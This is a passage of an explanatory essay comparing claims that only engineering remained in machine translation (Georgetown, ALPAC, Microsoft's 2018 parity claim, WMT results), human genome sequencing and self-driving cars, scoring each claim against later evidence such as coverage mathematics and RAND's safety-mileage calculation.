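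The Georgetown project itself supplied some of the evidence. When it tried to produce useful translations in 1962, after eight years of work, people had to correct the output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human ones. The committee found that uncorrected machine translations of scientific texts were mostly decipherable but sometimes wrong or misleading, and slow to read. In a test it cited, people reading raw machine output worked 21 per cent more slowly and understood 29 per cent less than people reading human translations. There was also no shortage of human translators to justify accepting these drawbacks.

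ALPAC saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", and American funding for it largely ended. Critics have called the committee short-sighted, with some justice, because it considered little beyond the needs of American agencies translating Russian. But it did recommend supporting computational linguistics as a science, without judging the work by how soon it might improve translation. The committee thus disagreed with Dostert about what kind of work remained, as well as how long it would take.

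### What was missing

Systems with handwritten rules kept improving after 1966 and found some uses. From 1970, the US Air Force used one to scan Russian documents, and from 1977 another translated Canadian weather forecasts into French. These systems did best when the text used a limited range of language or readers tolerated errors. Translation of general text improved when researchers stopped writing the rules by hand.

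The first large change came from IBM. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990), Peter Brown and colleagues proposed learning translation from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. For a French sentence f, their program looks for the English sentence e that is most probable given f. By Bayes' theorem, this is the e with the largest value of

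P(e) × P(f | e)

The first factor is how likely anyone is to write e in English, which the program estimates from English text alone. The second is how likely f is as a translation of e, which it estimates from the paired sentences.

Nobody has marked which word goes with which, so the program has to work that out too. Suppose it has only two pairs of phrases, *la maison* with "the house" and *la fleur* with "the flower". It first treats every match within a pair as equally likely and adds up the matches for each word. Since "the" occurs with *la* in both pairs, *maison* gets only a quarter of the weight for "the" but half of the weight for "house". On the next pass, the program therefore matches *maison* to "house" with a probability of two-thirds. Over many passes and millions of sentences, this produces a usable dictionary without a linguist.

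On balance this was a discovery, though it drew on older ideas. In 1949, five years before the Georgetown demonstration, the mathematician Warren Weaver had used the new theory of information to suggest treating translation as a kind of code-breaking. But in 1954 nobody had a method for learning the hidden matches between words, or knew that counting would work better than grammar. Computers that could do the counting and large collections of paired text in electronic form were also missing, but those were engineering problems.

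Neural translation replaced the tables of counts with a neural network, a program made of many simple units whose connections change during training. Early versions, in 2014, converted the whole source sentence into a list of numbers of fixed length and produced the translation from that list, which worked badly for long sentences. The same year, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio found a remedy they called attention. Before producing each word, the network calculates how much weight to give every word of the source, so it can use a distant word as easily as a nearby one. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google built the Transformer, a network based almost entirely on attention. The training method dated from the 1980s, and putting such systems into service took a great deal of engineering. But attention was new, and the later systems depended on it, so this step also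 counts as a discovery.

Large language models are the hardest of the three to classify. Most are Transformers trained to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text in many languages, and they translate when asked. Making them was largely a matter of using more text, more computing and more money. But it was a finding, and a surprise to many researchers, that a system not built for translation could learn to translate well by predicting text. This also answered Bar-Hillel, because a model trained on text about children, toy boxes and playpens can pick the right meaning of "pen" without anyone entering the sizes of the objects.

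### Microsoft's claim of 2018

In March 2018, Microsoft announced that it had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese into English. Hany Hassan and colleagues presented the evidence in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores people gave a system's translations and the scores they gave human ones.

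The test used a public set of about 2,000 sentences from the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation, known as WMT. Bilingual crowd workers saw a Chinese sentence with one English translation and scored the translation from 0 to 100, without knowing whether a person or a machine had produced it. They saw each sentence without the rest of its article. Microsoft's best system scored as well as professional translations the company had commissioned, and significantly better than a crowd-sourced version. The company said this did not mean machine translation was solved. It also published its translations so that others could check the result, and two groups did so within months.

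Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk, in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), asked professional translators to choose between translations by Microsoft's system and by a human. Some raters saw single sentences and others saw whole articles. When asked which version conveyed the Chinese better, raters who saw single sentences chose the machine 50 per cent of the time and the human 41 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. Those who saw whole articles chose the human 52 per cent of the time and the machine 37 per cent, a statistically significant difference. When asked which version was better English, raters preferred the human in both conditions, so the lack of context cannot have been the only problem with the original test.

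In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Antonio Toral and colleagues used different raters and checked which language the test sentences were originally written in. About half of the Chinese sentences had been translated from English news for the test. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing and to keep traces of the first language, which makes it easier to translate back into English. On sentences originally written in Chinese, raters ranked the human translations significantly higher than the machine translations. Professional translators saw a wider gap between the two than non-professionals did, and agreed with each other more.

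All these tests used the same machine translations, so the result changed because the original test could not detect certain kinds of error. Microsoft's system translated one sentence at a time. In one article it translated the name of a phone service several different ways, and each looked passable until a reader saw them together.

Inexpert raters also make a difference in quality harder to detect, and parity was defined as the absence of a detectable difference. Suppose that careful readers would prefer the human translation 60 per cent of the time and the machine's 40 per cent. If half of the judgements are made at random, the split shrinks to 55 and 45, and it takes about four times as many judgements to detect. A test with poor raters or too few of them is therefore more likely to result in a finding of parity, whatever the quality of the translations. It would have been fairer to set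 a margin in advance and show that the difference between machine and human fell within it.

### Where machines match professionals now

WMT runs a public contest every year in which teams translate new texts without seeing the human versions, a blind test like the one used in protein folding. *REBEAL* (2026) re-examined WMT's detailed error ratings and found that human translations ranked first for five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but second, sixth, eighth and ninth in 2024.

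The 2025 contest is the best evidence by language, and its design met much of the criticism from 2018. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe how they used only texts originally written in the source language, deliberately picked difficult ones where they had enough to choose from, and showed raters the passages in the context of their documents. Many of the raters were professional translators or linguists. They marked errors and then gave each passage a score out of 100:

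| Translation | Human | Best machine |
|---|---|---|
| English into Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English into Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English into Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English into Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| English into Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 |
| English into Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| English into Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Czech into German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English into Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |

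(Different people rated each language, so only the two scores in a row can be compared.)

Human translators ranked first on their own in five of the fifteen pairs that included a human translation: the first four in the table and Japanese into Chinese. They tied for first with two machines in English into Korean. At least one machine beat them in the other nine pairs, which also include Serbian and Bhojpuri. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did at least as well as the human translators in ten pairs.

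The "human" translations here came from a translation agency working to a brief. Kocmi and colleagues point out that such work doesn't get the checking that a published book or a sworn translation does, so the table compares machines with ordinary professional work rather than the best. The ratings are also noisy: for English into Chinese, the correlation between different raters' scores for the same passages was only 0.23. A researcher who went through the Serbian ratings found that raters had overlooked nonexistent words in the translations, but when she rescored 40 of the documents, Gemini still scored higher than the human translator.

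The type of text also matters. Transcribed speech was the hardest, probably because the automatic transcripts contained errors. The best system for Estonian, for example, scored 71 on speech and 97 on fiction. The fiction score needs some caution, since the English fiction was a single amateur story and raters looking for errors may not penalise flat prose. For Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, machine output was largely unusable. Gemini scored 9.8 out of 100 and the human translator 9.6, but when a professional translation scores that low, the translation or the rating is probably faulty.

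The 2026 contest provides less evidence about parity because the organisers decided in advance that many language pairs would have no human version (WMT 2026). *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues 2026) recalculated the results from the published ratings for sixteen pairs, six of which included human work. Translations that people wrote from scratch came first overall, while machine output that people had corrected came second or eighth, depending on how the scores were averaged.

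These results may not mean that human translators are doing better against machines than before. Three of the six pairs were English into Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, where human translators had already won in 2025, and the systems were not all scored on the same texts. The ratings do confirm that machines have trouble with material that isn't plain text. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 on text-only documents and 75 on those that came with video or screenshots.

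Kanojia and colleagues also found that automatic scoring can still rate a wrong translation highly if it is fluent. They used such scores to pick the best of 26 machine translations for each of 3,277 documents. About 150 of the chosen translations were in the wrong language, often good Russian instead of Kazakh or Armenian.

### Scoring the two claims

Dostert's target was useful translation in important subjects and several languages. A year later he described the aim as clear and complete output from unprepared text, needing at most some revision of style. By that standard, his claim that only engineering remained was wrong, because scientific work remained too. A decade of well-funded work on rules did not meet the standard, and the methods that eventually met it rested on at least two discoveries that nobody had made in 1954. A more generous reading would accept any translation that specialists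 could use. The rule-based systems of the 1970s produced such translations, so on that reading the claim scores "held for a narrower target". The stricter reading is closer to what the audience in New York heard. He missed his timetable on either reading, and the miss counts because the funding he had made a condition did arrive.

In March 2018, Microsoft claimed that its system had already reached human parity, rather than that only engineering remained. The claim held only for isolated sentences judged by crowd workers. An informed reader of the headline would have expected parity on news articles, which the system had not reached.

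Machines have since outperformed agency translators from English into Chinese, but the 2025 contest did not include Chinese into English, the direction Microsoft had targeted, so it cannot show when machines reached that target. Most of the later progress came from much larger relatives of the Transformer, which Microsoft was already using. Someone who said in 2018 that only scale was missing would therefore have had a much better case than Dostert.

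## Sequencing the human genome: a production plan that worked, with a gap

Garvin's translation codes worked for sixty sentences but could not cover a whole language. Geneticists in the mid-1980s had a better starting point, because their method of reading DNA worked on nearly any short piece, and they could in principle treat a whole genome as many short pieces. They didn't know whether anyone could afford to read enough of the pieces and put them back in order.

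A genome is an organism's complete DNA. The human genome contains about 3 billion chemical units called bases, spread across 24 kinds of chromosome. Bases come in four types, A, C, G and T, and sequencing a genome means finding their order. Genes are stretches of DNA that cells use as instructions, mostly for making proteins. Only about 1.5 per cent of human DNA codes for protein.

### Reading DNA and putting it together

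In 1977, Frederick Sanger published the sequencing method that the project later used. DNA has two strands, in which A always pairs with T and C with G. Technicians take many copies of one strand and add an enzyme that builds the matching strand base by base. They supply ordinary bases and a few altered ones that stop the enzyme from adding more. If the new strand should be ATGC, some copies stop at A, others at AT, ATG or ATGC. In the automated version, each kind of altered base carries a different coloured dye. An electric field then pulls the new strands through a gel, where shorter ones travel faster, so a detector records the colours for A, T, G and C in that order.

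After several hundred bases, strands that differ by a single base are too close together to tell apart. LibreTexts' *Whole Genome Sequencing* gives 700 bases as the upper limit for one read. To sequence anything longer, laboratories break many copies of the DNA at random, read the pieces and look for overlaps. If one read ends in GATTACA and another begins with TTACAGC, they may well join as GATTACAGC. Real assembly programs require longer overlaps, because short ones often occur by chance.

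### A project that critics called drudgery

In May 1985 Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist and chancellor of the University of California at Santa Cruz, held the first meeting on sequencing the whole human genome. By December, Charles DeLisi and David Smith at the Department of Energy were planning a federal programme. Cook-Deegan, in *The Human Genome Project* (1991), reports that Smith expected critics to call the work technical drudgery and not science. DeLisi answered that there would be "some grind", and that the choice was between spreading it over 30 years and compressing it into 10.

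Critics objected to the project at a June 1986 meeting at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Walter Gilbert, who had won a Nobel Prize for another sequencing method, told the audience that laboratories were reading about 2 million bases a year and would need over a thousand years to sequence the human genome at that rate. He proposed a dedicated effort of 30,000 person-years, which would cost $3 billion at a dollar a base. *Early Skirmishes*, a chapter of Cook-Deegan's book *The Gene Wars*, describes the uproar that followed. The geneticist David Botstein got loud applause when he warned against a project that would "indenture all of us, especially the young people". Robert Weinberg, a cancer biologist, later complained that geneticists would be wading through "a sea of drivel" to reach a few islands of information.

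Some critics also doubted the technology. Sidney Kushner wrote to The Scientist that it had taken considerable effort to sequence a virus of 49,000 bases, and that nobody had finished the bacterium *E. coli*, which has about 4 million. The biologist David Baltimore thought the human genome would take 100 years. *Notes from a Revolution*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that this would have been about right if the technology had stayed as it was in 1985.

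But the most heated objection was that the project was only engineering, and therefore a dull way to spend money that biologists needed for research. Fusion's promoters had used the same description as a selling point. Supporters of the genome project said that sequencing had become "technically feasible", but it still wasn't in 1990. Cook-Deegan suggests they could accurately have said that the remaining problems could probably be solved "without conceptual breakthroughs or revolutionary technological innovations", and that is the claim scored here.

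The National Research Council backed the project with a plan in February 1988. Its panel, led by the biochemist Bruce Alberts, included Botstein and other sceptics. It recommended spending $200 million a year for 15 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$3-Billion Effort to Map Every Human Gene Sought*. Laboratories would first map the chromosomes, study simpler organisms and develop better methods, and leave most of the human sequencing until it was cheaper. The panel wanted projects that could improve the scale or efficiency of the work five- to tenfold. This was more sensible than buying thousands of the machines available in 1986, and it won over the sceptics.

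The $3 billion estimate was less reliable than it looked. Gilbert had multiplied 3 billion bases by a dollar each. The panel reached the same total by estimating how many people and laboratories it could usefully fund. Botstein offered annual budgets of $50 million, $100 million and $200 million, and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, added a fourth option of $500 million so that his colleagues wouldn't just choose the middle one. Cook-Deegan calls all such estimates of the time "highly subjective intuitions".

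### From coverage to a budget

In 1988 Eric Lander and Michael Waterman published a better basis for planning. They were writing about maps made from random pieces of DNA, but the same mathematics applies to reads. Suppose a laboratory takes N reads of L bases each from random places in a genome of G bases. The coverage, c = NL/G, is the average number of times it reads each base. One read includes a given base with probability L/G, so it misses that base with probability 1 − L/G. The probability that all N reads miss it is

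(1 − L/G)^N ≈ e^(−NL/G) = e^(−c)

At c = 8 this is about 0.000335. In a genome of 3 billion bases, about 1 million therefore go unread.

The same reasoning gives the number of gaps. A gap follows a read if no other read starts within that read. The probability of this is also about e^(−c), so there are about N × e^(−c) gaps. The table assumes reads of 500 bases and a cost of one cent per base read, the price used in *Human Whole-Genome Shotgun Sequencing* (Weber and Myers, 1997).

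| Coverage | Reads | Bases unread | Gaps | Cost of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 million | 1.1 billion | 2.2 million | $30 million |
| 5 | 30 million | 20 million | 200,000 | $150 million |
| 8 | 48 million | 1 million | 16,000 | $240 million |
| 10 | 60 million | 140,000 | 2,700 | $300 million |

Raising coverage from eightfold to ninefold costs another $30 million and closes about 9,400 gaps, at about $3,200 each. The next $30 million closes only 3,900, at about $7,700 each. Technicians can also close gaps one at a time, so a laboratory should stop random reading once that method is cheaper. A planner can calculate all this before buying a machine. Neither Dostert nor the Congress of 1980 could make such a calculation for their projects.

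The model assumes that reads fall at random and that a program can place each one correctly. The first assumption is roughly true, although some human DNA grows poorly in the bacteria that laboratories used to copy it. The second fails where sequences repeat. About half of the human genome consists of sequences that occur in many places, including a million or so copies of one about 300 bases long. Around the centromere, the part of a chromosome that cells pull on when they divide, a unit of about 171 bases repeats thousands of times in a row. Reads of 500 bases from such a region look almost identical, so a program can't determine which copy each came from. A laboratory could read every base there eight times, or even eighty, and still not know the order.

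### The shotgun dispute of 1997

By 1997 the public project was sequencing the genome clone by clone. Laboratories used bacteria to copy pieces of human DNA, often about 130,000 bases long. They worked out where each piece belonged on a chromosome, then broke up and read the pieces one at a time. James Weber and Gene Myers proposed skipping the mapping step, breaking up the whole genome at once and using computers to assemble the sequence.

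Weber and Myers planned to read both ends of each fragment. Two reads from the ends of a fragment about 10,000 bases long lie roughly that far apart, so a program can use them to bridge a shorter repeat. They simulated tenfold coverage of a chromosome of 400 million bases, and in all 100 runs a single chain of linked sequences spanned the chromosome. For the whole genome they expected about 16,000 small gaps, several times what the simple formula gives, partly because they ignored overlaps that fell inside repeats. They estimated the cost at $390 million over three years, compared with $900 million for the clone-by-clone method.

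Philip Green of the University of Washington replied in the same issue with *Against a Whole-Genome Shotgun* (1997). He pointed out that the simulation had not assembled anything. Weber and Myers had placed reads at known positions and assumed that a program would join them correctly wherever they overlapped outside a repeat. They had also scattered short repeats evenly, whereas the real genome has duplicated stretches of tens or hundreds of thousands of bases, some more than 99.9 per cent identical.

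People also inherit two slightly different copies of each chromosome. When two reads almost match, they may come from the two copies of the same place or from two different places. A clone contains DNA from only one copy, so it avoids this confusion. Green worried most that nobody would discover a failure until the end, after the money had been spent. He also expected the shotgun to cost more, perhaps twice as much, because it needed more reads and made gaps harder to fill.

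Green used the same coverage formula as his opponents. He expected fivefold coverage of one strand to leave a gap every 15,000 bases, the figure the formula gives for 500-base reads. The two sides disagreed about repeats, which the formula leaves out.

The National Institutes of Health turned down a pilot project, and Myers joined Celera, the company Craig Venter launched in 1998 to sequence the genome privately. In February 2001 Celera published a sequence of 2.91 billion bases, which it credited to the shotgun method. John Sulston, who led the British part of the public project, recalls in *The Common Thread* (2002), a memoir written with Georgina Ferry, that his side read the paper with some suspicion. Celera had added the public project's data to its own, so the result was not a clean test of the method.

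Weber and Myers were right that the shotgun could produce a good draft quickly. In December 2002 Powledge reported in *Shotgun sequencing comes of age* that the method had become a conventional way to sequence genomes and had produced a draft of the mouse genome better than the first human draft. But in 2004 researchers who compared Celera's assembly with the public sequence found that Celera's had merged or lost many of the long, nearly identical duplications, as Green had predicted.

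### The result in 2003

On 14 April 2003 the public project announced that it had finished, two years ahead of its 15-year schedule. It reported spending $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, slightly less than planned. Morrow, in *The Payoff of Big Science*, cites the Battelle Institute's figure of $3.8 billion, which isn't adjusted for inflation. Both totals include maps, other organisms and new technology as well as human sequencing. The sequencing machines had become far faster, but they still used Sanger's chemistry from 1977.

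The sequence had fewer than one error in 10,000 bases. It covered about 99 per cent of the gene-rich part of the genome, but only about 92 per cent of the whole. Eightfold coverage should leave 0.03 per cent unread, so the shortfall was more than 200 times larger than expected. Most of the missing sequence was repeats that the project's leaders had set aside because no available method could assemble them. Weber and Myers had already conceded in 1997 that neither their method nor its rival could perfectly assemble long runs of repeats such as those at centromeres.

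### The last 8 per cent

In March 2022 the Telomere-to-Telomere consortium published a human genome sequence of 3.055 billion bases. It included nearly 200 million bases that the previous standard version lacked, many of them in centromeres and in the short arms of five chromosomes.

The consortium relied on two ways of reading much longer pieces of DNA. In the first, a detector records a coloured flash each time a single copying enzyme at the bottom of a tiny well adds a base. The DNA is joined into a ring, so the enzyme goes round many times and software can average out the errors. The resulting reads are about 20,000 bases long and about 99.9 per cent accurate. In the second, a voltage pulls a strand through a protein pore in a membrane, and the bases change the electric current in recognisable ways. These reads are less accurate but can exceed 100,000 bases. The accurate reads revealed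 small differences between copies of a repeat, and the very long ones spanned stretches where the copies had too few differences to tell them apart.

The consortium also avoided the confusion between inherited copies that had worried Green. It used cells from an abnormal pregnancy in which all the DNA came from one sperm and had then doubled, so the two copies of each chromosome were almost identical. These cells had no Y chromosome, and researchers completed the sequence of one in 2023.

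It is hard to say whether long-read sequencing was new science. Biologists already knew about copying enzymes, fluorescent dyes and protein pores in 1988, and most of the later work was invention: slowing the strand down, making the wells and decoding a noisy signal. But it was only in 1996 that researchers first reported that a voltage could drive single strands of DNA or RNA through a pore and produce a measurable signal, which was a finding about how these molecules behave.

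The claim that only engineering remained is scored here as "held for a narrower target". Known principles were enough to sequence about 92 per cent of the genome, including nearly all the genes, and the project finished that part on schedule. A reader who counts the pore experiment as invention could score the full claim as "held", with the date missed by 17 years.

### A text without an explanation

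In *Two Cheers for Human Gene Sequencing* (1986), Gilbert wrote that the sequence alone would not show what the genes were or how they worked. He thought there were 100,000 to 300,000 of them. The 1988 panel used 100,000, and Weber and Myers assumed 80,000 in 1997. When the public project published its draft in 2001, it estimated 30,000 to 40,000. In 2004, after finishing the sequence, it lowered the estimate to between 20,000 and 25,000. Current catalogues list slightly fewer than 20,000 protein-coding genes.

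In 2000 geneticists at Cold Spring Harbor opened a betting pool on the number of human genes. By the time they settled it in 2003, even the lowest of the several hundred bets, 25,947, looked too high. They had most of the genome's sequence but could not count the genes in it, because human genes are split into short pieces with long stretches of other DNA between them. Finding the genes took further experiments on what cells do with the DNA.

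The final number also raised the new question of how a person can differ so much from a millimetre-long worm with about as many protein-coding genes. The answer must lie largely in how cells control and combine their genes, which a list of genes doesn't explain. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) says the functions of many non-coding regions are still unknown.

The same problem exists in a far smaller genome. In 2016 Venter's institute built a bacterium with only 473 genes, having removed nearly everything it could live without. The builders knew every base, because they had made the DNA, but they did not know what 149 of the genes did. Researchers can have a complete list of parts without knowing what each part does, and this may also be true of lists of the features inside a language model.

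### The medical promises of 2000

At the White House on 26 June 2000, President Clinton said the genome would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention, and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases". Francis Collins, who led the public project, predicted a "complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" in perhaps 15 or 20 years. These predictions implied that the sequence was the main thing medicine lacked, which is a much stronger claim than that laboratories could read it.

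Diagnosis has improved most, above all for rare diseases that a change in a single gene can cause. In a British and Irish study published in 2023, researchers sequenced the genes of about 13,500 children with severe, unexplained developmental disorders and found a diagnosis for about 5,500. Reading a genome now costs a few hundred dollars. In a 2014 interview with Mohit Kumar Jolly, Gilbert said he hoped drugstores would offer it for roughly that price by 2020.

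Common diseases turned out to be much harder. By 2024 geneticists had linked more than 600 places in the genome to type 2 diabetes. Most change a person's risk only slightly and lie outside the coding parts of genes, so it is often unclear which gene is involved. In 2026 doctors still usually choose drugs for diabetes or high blood pressure without looking at the patient's genome.

Sickle cell disease shows that a treatment can require discoveries beyond the genome sequence. Scientists have known since 1949 that the disease results from a defect in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Cook-Deegan noted in 1991 that this knowledge had improved care but had not produced a cure. The genome sequence made it much easier to search many people's genomes, and in 2007 and 2008 such searches identified a gene that helps switch off fetal haemoglobin, the form babies make before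 birth. In 2012 biochemists showed how to turn CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, into a tool for cutting chosen DNA. In 2023 British and American regulators approved a treatment that uses CRISPR to make that gene less active, so that patients make fetal haemoglobin again.

In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia went further and treated a baby with a gene-editing drug they had designed for his mutation. That November, American regulators outlined a way to approve such treatments when a conventional trial is impractical. This approach comes close to what Clinton described, but only for one patient at a time and for diseases with a simple genetic cause.

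The medical claim counts as "failed because science remained", and it was not fulfilled on Collins's timetable. The claim would have held if he and Clinton had promised only better diagnosis of rare inherited diseases.

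## Self-driving cars: called solved in 2015, on the road a decade later

Genome planners could calculate how much DNA their machines would miss because they knew roughly how long the genome was. Engineers working on self-driving cars can't make a similar calculation, because nobody knows how many kinds of situation a car may meet on the road. Even so, in 2015 and 2016 some of the best-known people in the field announced that the problem was nearly solved.

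### The declarations

At Nvidia's developer conference on 17 March 2015, Tesla chief executive Elon Musk said of autonomous driving, "I almost view it as a solved problem," and expected to achieve it "in a few years" (Fortune, 2015).

Musk made his fullest statement that December, in an interview that Korosec (2015) published as *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*. "I think we have all the pieces," he said. He said the remaining work was to refine them and make them work in a huge number of environments, which would take thousands of people about two years. He wanted the car to have fewer accidents than a human driver, and the software to cope with millions of roads around the world in winter, rain and dust.

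Musk called this "level 4", then the top of the US government's scale, which meant that the car did all the driving for a whole trip. Today's common scale, from the engineering society SAE International, defines level 4 as driving without supervision under certain conditions and level 5 as doing so under all conditions, so Musk's target was closer to today's level 5.

On 1 June 2016, at the Code Conference in Rancho Palos Verdes, California, Elon Musk called autonomous driving "basically a solved problem". According to CDRinfo's *Tesla's Musk Talks About Robot Cars, People on Mars* (2016), he made an exception for city driving at 30 to 40 miles per hour, which was still "a little dodgy" and is much of what a taxi does. He said complete autonomy was less than two years away and expected regulators to take at least another year.

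Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, made a less sweeping claim. According to the BBC's *TED 2015*, he told the TED conference in March 2015 that his eldest son, then 11, would be old enough to take a driving test in about four and a half years, and that his team was determined to make the test unnecessary. Urmson gave a timetable but did not say that the science was finished.

Carmakers announced dates too. In 2013 Nissan promised self-driving cars by 2020. In August 2016 Ford promised that a car without a steering wheel or pedals would carry paying passengers in 2021. General Motors told investors in 2017 that it would launch driverless taxis in large cities in 2019.

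### From the motorway to the city

Cars could steer themselves long before 2015. In July 1995 Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan whose computer steered for 98 per cent of about 2,850 miles. They steered the other 50 or so miles and worked the accelerator and brake themselves. Most of the route was motorway.

Motorways are comparatively easy because the traffic all moves the same way and nobody is supposed to be on foot. Google's cars also began mainly on motorways in 2009, where they needed only a basic geometric picture of their surroundings, according to 9to5Google's *Self-driving car project head Chris Urmson on how the cars see*. In a city, a car's software has three jobs:

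- Sensing: it combines data from cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, to work out where the car is and what is around it.
- Prediction: it estimates where each of those things may go in the next few seconds. A cyclist coming up behind a parked van will probably swing out.
- Planning: it chooses a path and a speed that are safe for the likely outcomes, without stopping the car for every unlikely one.

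A mistake in one of a self-driving car's tasks can cause mistakes in others. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Federal investigators found that the sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded her earlier positions and started predicting her path again. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. The employee assigned to supervise the car was looking at a phone.

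### Why rare events dominate

Suppose a trip involves 50 situations that need judgement, such as a merge, a junction or a delivery van blocking the lane. If the car handles each one correctly 99 per cent of the time, its chance of finishing the trip without a mistake is 0.99^50, or about 0.61, so it makes at least one mistake on roughly two trips in five.

| Success per situation | Trips with at least one mistake |
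|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 2 in 5 |
| 99.9 per cent | 1 in 20 |
| 99.99 per cent | 1 in 200 |
| 99.999 per cent | 1 in 2,000 |

At 99.99 per cent, a service that gives 50,000 rides a day would still make a mistake on about 250 of them, though most mistakes are harmless. Each row is also harder to reach than the one before, because engineers fix the common problems first and the remaining ones rarely recur. Urmson told his TED audience about a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck in the road. Google's car slowed down and handled the situation, but no one would have thought to test for it.

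How much practice helps depends on how the rare events are distributed. If there were 1,000 kinds of odd situation, each turning up once in a million miles on average, a car would meet one of them about every 1,000 miles. After 1.3 million miles, about as far as Google's cars had driven themselves by the end of 2015, the fleet would have met all but about 270 kinds, by the same formula that gave the unread share of the genome. It would then meet an unfamiliar kind only about every 3,700 miles.

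Suppose instead there are a million kinds of odd situation, each turning up once in a billion miles. A car still encounters one every 1,000 miles, but after 1.3 million miles the fleet has encountered only about 1,300 of the million kinds, so nearly every odd situation is still new. More driving barely helps unless the software can handle situations unlike any it has encountered. Musk seems to have believed the road was more like this second case, since he mocked a rival for thinking that 2,000 lines of code could cover "the 8 billion corner cases of earth". He was right, which makes his two-year estimate harder to understand.

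### How many miles would show that a car is safe

Rare events also make safety hard to prove. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do.

Suppose that a fleet causes R deaths per mile. It gets through one mile without a death with probability 1 − R, and through n miles with probability (1 − R)^n, which is very close to e^(−nR). To be confident to degree C that the true rate is below R, a tester needs enough miles that a fleet as dangerous as R would have had only a 1 − C chance of avoiding a death. Setting e^(−nR) equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives

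n = −ln(1 − C) / R

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. That distance is −ln(0.05), or about 3, divided by the 2013 rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it.

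That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock put the distance at about 5 billion miles. Over that distance human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the cars about 43. The difference of 11 is just large enough to rule out chance at 95 per cent confidence.

In April 2016 Paddock said that no developer had driven more than about 1.3 million miles (Fortune, 2016). Over that distance, even a fleet with ten times the death rate of human drivers would have had an 87 per cent chance of causing no deaths. When Musk called the problem basically solved that June, no one had the data to show that any car met his condition of being safer than a person.

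Injuries are easier to study because they are about 70 times as common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula gives just under 4 million miles.

### The setbacks

By 2019, when his son was about to become old enough for a learner's permit, Urmson had left Google to run another self-driving company, Aurora. "I think none of us really understood just how hard this problem was," he said in a PCMag interview that SelfDrivingCars360 reposted. He said the first challenge was still to make the technology good enough, and he expected small services to start within five years. That forecast proved accurate in October 2020, when Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix.

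The carmakers did much worse. Nissan, General Motors and Ford all missed their target dates, and in October 2022 Ford gave up on Argo AI, the venture it was backing with Volkswagen.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, which is usually sensible after a minor collision. But the pedestrian was under the car, and it dragged her about 20 feet.

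California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. The project ended largely because of lost trust and high costs, so its closure is little evidence of whether Cruise's cars lacked some scientific principle.

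### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo's service grew slowly at first. Waymo did not report its first million miles without a human driver until February 2023, more than two years after opening to the public (Waymo, 2023). Weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. In September 2026, Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought the service to 14 cities, according to Compton (2026), *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. That month it gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone, as Hubbard (2026) calculates from state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

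By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, adjusting for where in each city its cars drive most. Its cars had 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. They also had 82 per cent fewer crashes with any reported injury.

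The total is just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their formula assumes no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In one of these crashes, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo. The company counts such crashes regardless of fault, and says it doesn't yet have enough miles to compare deaths separately.

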